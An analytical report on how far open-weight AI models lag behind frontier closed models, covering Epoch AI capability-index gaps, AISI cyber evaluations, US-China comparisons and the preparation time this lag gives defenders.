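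Scarce computing capacity limits what a thief could do with a model that is good at AI research. On the assumptions above, running the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform would take nearly 22,000 H100s. The new American rule on remote access applies at 750 chips, which would support only about 1,000 agents. A thief with that many chips could run the leader's best model, but far fewer copies of it than the leader can, and would have few chips left for experiments.

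An actor can try to rent more chips, but in a shortage chip owners may prefer to keep them for their own use. A government can also restrict rentals, which is much easier than recovering a model that people have already downloaded.

Some dangers require few chips. A single copy of a model may be able to produce instructions for making a pathogen, so limiting chips does little to prevent that harm once the weights are out. But an attacker that wants to search thousands of networks for weaknesses, or deceive millions of people individually, needs many copies at once. The 11 agents on the small server would take about three months to finish a job of 1,000 agent-days, while a large provider could finish it within a day if the work divides into enough independent parts. If each step has to wait for the one before, the provider's extra copies don't help, and the small actor finishes about as quickly.

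## How large the gaps have been so far

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) behind the frontier since January 2026. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average gap was three months and about 7 points.

The increase is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the earlier average covers nearly three years and the later one only five months. The scores of old models also changed between the two estimates. OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points behind GPT-5 in the October 2025 data but less than 3 points behind in the May 2026 data.

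Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. If it holds, an 8-point lead means that the best closed model can handle tasks about three times as long.

### Why 8 points and four months don't match

At 15 points a year, the frontier takes 6.4 months to gain 8 points, not four months. The difference comes mostly from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, it counts as having caught up. Epoch AI says that if the open model's central estimate had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months, which is close to the 6.4 months.

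Under a strict rule, tiny differences in score can change the measured gap. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, just short of the 150.00 scored by GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max came out 13 days later and passed GPT-5 with 150.16. The generous rule avoids this problem, but it measures the age of the newest closed model that is not clearly better than the open one. The six-month figure is more useful for estimating when an open model will probably be as good as a closed one.

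The lag also grows between releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60 when it came out on 20 April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was still the best open model in the index on 28 May, so by the strict rule the lag had grown to more than six months. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the wait between releases. Studies that compare only release dates omit this wait and tend to report shorter lags. Epoch AI's scores imply that the gap in points also fluctuated, between about 6 and 9.5 points from January to May.

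### How long GPT-4 and o1 stayed ahead

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the open model that people usually credit with matching it, 16 months later. That gap is much longer than the three-month average, but Llama was also close to the newest closed models when it came out. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, it scored 128.05, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released ten weeks before Llama, scored 128.42.

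Both figures are correct, because they measure different things. Counting forward from GPT-4 shows how long its capability level stayed closed. Counting back from Llama shows how old a closed model had to be for Llama to match it. The two differ most when the frontier rises slowly, as it did in the year after GPT-4, because an open model that reaches an old level is then close to the current one. Counting back is the only option for the newest closed models, since nobody has matched them yet.

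It is harder to say when open models caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which came out in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 reached some of the same score thresholds on several benchmarks after 4.3 months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that catching up took 8.5 months, until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models had still not caught up after 11 months.

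The last of these results comes from WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. A model writes code for each task, gets five tries per run and is scored on its best result. By mid-2025, models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had roughly matched the updated R1 but not passed it. The post concludes that the gap doesn't seem to be shrinking, but calls this tentative because there were few data points. It also found that open models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level.

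Cloutier and colleagues conclude the opposite. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure, on benchmarks that mattered in each, how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. They say this time has halved with each era. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

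Three eras are very little evidence for a halving trend, especially since the researchers chose the eras and models afterwards and admit that the choice of models is subjective. R1 also had less to make up, starting the second era 12.1 points behind on their scale, whereas Llama 2 started the first 35.8 points behind. Since then, catching up has become slightly slower if the original R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months, but faster if only the updated version matched it.

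### Cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or breaking encryption. The easiest are meant for people with some technical background, and the hardest for specialists with at least ten years' experience. Given five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. The result held at all four levels of difficulty.

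The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks where a model must complete a whole attack. One of them has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Such a gap is to be expected if small differences in skill add up over a long task. But AISI considers this result weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

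In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The two estimates overlap.

- **Different tests.** Epoch AI uses a version of the ECI for cyber capabilities. As Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes it, the index combined about fifteen benchmarks, including AISI's own. Most of them test whether a model can exploit a known weakness. Some are new and hard enough to separate the very best models.
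- **Different dates.** GLM-5.3 came out in August. If Epoch AI counts from then, six to seven months leads back to January or February, about the same closed level that GLM-5.2 had reached in AISI's short tasks. The lag would then have grown simply because two months had passed.
- **Different comparisons.** AISI looks for a closed model with similar results, while Epoch AI locates the open model on a single scale. When the frontier moves in large steps, this can easily change the answer by a month or two.

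AISI gave open and closed models the same number of tokens, although the open models cost less to run. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore let an open model work for longer or try more often. Open models may lag by less at equal cost than at equal token counts, although extra tokens don't help a model that is stuck.

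### Tuning, secrecy and faulty tests

Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and some of its questions may end up in their training data. In the spring of 2026, open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions aren't freely available, so the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

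These figures come from about 110 cases in which a closed model reached a certain score, such as 45% or 50%, and an open model later reached it too. Few benchmarks have been run on every important model, so the figures depend partly on judgements, most of them made by Claude Opus 4.7, about whether an untested model would have reached the score first. Some of the private tests are also only partly private. For example, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and such access could make closed models look better than they are and the gap look larger.

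Still, the pattern is plausible, and Epoch AI gives the same reason why its own four-month estimate may be too low. Ordinary use also suggests a larger gap. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on the composite score that Cloutier and colleagues use, but they say their firm still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

Unreleased models hide part of the gap too. Epoch AI can only score a model that has enough public results, and leading developers sometimes keep their best models to themselves. Models may also be months old by the time they are released. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Open models took about 23 months to match it counting from the end of training, rather than 16 counting from release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of training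 for Claude Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Open developers also need time to prepare a release, so only the difference between their delay and the leading developers' delay should be added to the gap.

Tests that have become too easy make the gap look smaller. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 seemed about equally good at cyberattacks at first, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests. Newer, harder benchmarks showed that the later version of Mythos was well ahead.

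The highest achievable score on a test can be far below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can use 898 real software flaws to take control of a program, but estimates that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws. A model that succeeds on 60% may therefore have almost no room left to improve. Very hard tests, in contrast, are unreliable for comparing weak models. yaroslavvb warns that models from 2023 score so low on the Artificial Analysis index, which uses today's difficult benchmarks, that their order is unreliable. This makes lags from that period unreliable too.

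Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Organisations that want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through an outside hosting company instead of the developer's own service. The hosting company can make setup mistakes that slightly lower a model's scores and are hard to detect. This affects private tests most, so it may explain part of the difference between private and public results. AISI also used outside hosts, and says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them.

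### American and Chinese developers

Since mid-2024, the gap between open and closed models has been almost the same as the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all the best open models have been Chinese. Counting only Chinese open models hardly changes the results on the 17 benchmarks after Llama 3.1. Before that, Chinese models were further behind than Meta's.

The main official evaluations come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but was still behind the American frontier.

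The V4 Pro result covers cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found the model close to GPT-5, while DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to much newer American models. V4 Pro nearly matched the best models in mathematics. AISI tested it on cyber tasks too, so readers can compare four answers for a single release.

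| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closest American model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Under 3 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months or more |
| CAISI's full evaluation | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI's results also show the gap between the two countries widening. The Decoder notes that the gap has stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index, and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI does describe itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so caution is reasonable. But the private benchmarks also suggest a gap of eight months, and the people who run them have no such mission. Part of the disagreement probably reflects the choice of tests, since CAISI gives weight to abstract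 reasoning and cybersecurity, where V4 Pro was weak.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at around 3%, the lowest on record. The percentage depends heavily on the scale used. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 was 5% below the best closed model in May, but that 5% represented about half a year of progress. On the Artificial Analysis index in late November, the leading Chinese model was 28% below Claude Fable 5.2.

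Rankings change even faster. Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models. A comparison made just after a Chinese release will therefore usually show a smaller gap than one made two months later.

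In November, Tom's Hardware warned that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the limits of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. There was no sign of this yet in early December, when Raschka counted a gap of 93 days for the best open model, but that count comes from a general index, and Chinese models tend to look best on indexes of that kind.

### Turnover among the leaders

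Leading closed developers are much closer to one another than to their followers. The table shows the highest score each of several developers reached with a generally available model, using the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate.

| Developer | Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 159.35 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 156.63 | 2.7 |
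| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 156.18 | 3.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April | 155.11 | 4.2 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.60 | 7.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | April | 150.16 | 9.2 |

The American developers were about two months apart. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a score that Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed eight weeks earlier, and Muse Spark reached a score that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed two months earlier.

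Epoch AI counts 17 changes of lead on the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI with GPT-5.2 in December, Google again with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and OpenAI again with GPT-5.4 Pro in March. Leaders now release models more often, too. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that a new frontier model came out every 213 days in their first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third.

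Some of these changes may not be real. GPT-5.2 Pro scored only 0.7 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro only 1.1 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The uncertainty interval around a typical score is about 10 points wide. Differences between models are more certain than this interval suggests, because errors in the benchmarks affect many models alike, but a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

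Frequent turnover in the lead is evidence that no developer's advantage was already compounding by mid-2026, since a company whose models sped up its research enough to outrun everyone else should have stayed in front. The turnover is much weaker evidence about later years, because AI systems took over a large share of research work only during 2026. It also doesn't show that followers are catching up, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can keep overtaking one another while all three pull further ahead of everyone else.

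### Followers that raise their spending

In the model of Gundlach and colleagues, a developer with a fixed budget falls almost half a year further behind every year, which adds up to about a year and a half from January 2023 to May 2026. The roughly steady lag of open-weight leaders doesn't test this prediction, because their budgets aren't fixed.

Meta used about 8 × 10²³ operations to train Llama 2 70B in July 2023 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train Llama 3.1 405B a year later, a 47-fold increase. DeepSeek went from 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3 in December 2024 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro 16 months later, according to Epoch AI's estimates. At the usual rate of hardware progress, the same budget would have bought about 1.6 times as many operations after those 16 months, so DeepSeek probably spent nearly twice as much on V4 Pro's final training run as on V3's. Moonshot almost doubled its training compute in less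 than seven months, between Kimi K2 and K2.5.

These companies can afford to keep growing. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and that its market value rose about tenfold to $65 billion in the six months after its January 2026 stock market listing. But its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, which means much of its growth depends on investors.

The Chinese developers nevertheless use much less compute than their American rivals. Even V4 Pro took less than half as much to train as GPT-4 did in 2023, and about a seventh of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative. Better methods, distillation and other know-how from the leaders must make up much of the difference. The lag therefore reflects both knowledge from the leaders and growing budgets, and nobody can tell from the lag alone how much each contributes.

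The average also follows whichever open model is best on a given day. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all been near the front at different times, but each has been further behind than the group for much of the time. Testing the fixed-budget model properly would mean tracking the best model that anyone can train for the same sum each year. The lags in this section are little guide to how far behind a university laboratory or a small company would be.

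### Time for defenders to prepare

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. When a closed model gains a new hacking skill, its developer can monitor users, block dangerous requests and ban attackers. Once an open model has the same skill, anyone can run it privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. In the months between, defenders with access to the closed model can use it to find and fix weaknesses.

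At least some of them have used that time. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so they could secure their software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities that month than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Much of the increase may come from higher spending on the search rather than a better model. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked.

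Open models may need longer than four to seven months to match Mythos, which would take them past the autumn of 2026. AISI based that range on how long open models took to reach the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026, and warns that they may not repeat the jump that followed. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If open models stay four to seven months behind that trend, they will reach Mythos's level 11 to 14 months after its April release, between March and June 2027. If they can copy whatever caused the jump, they could get there much sooner.

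The window is also shorter for some skills than for others. The security company AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. Recognising a flaw that someone points to is easier than finding it in a large program, but AISLE's result suggests that open models may be closer behind in finding weaknesses than in exploiting them. Uren (2026) goes further, arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models have already made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. He was commenting on a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI is making attacks faster and more sophisticated.

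Preparation time helps most with flaws that a defender can repair once, and does little for flaws that appear every week. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The developers had already found and repaired those flaws, so in such cases users' protection depends on how quickly the update reaches them.
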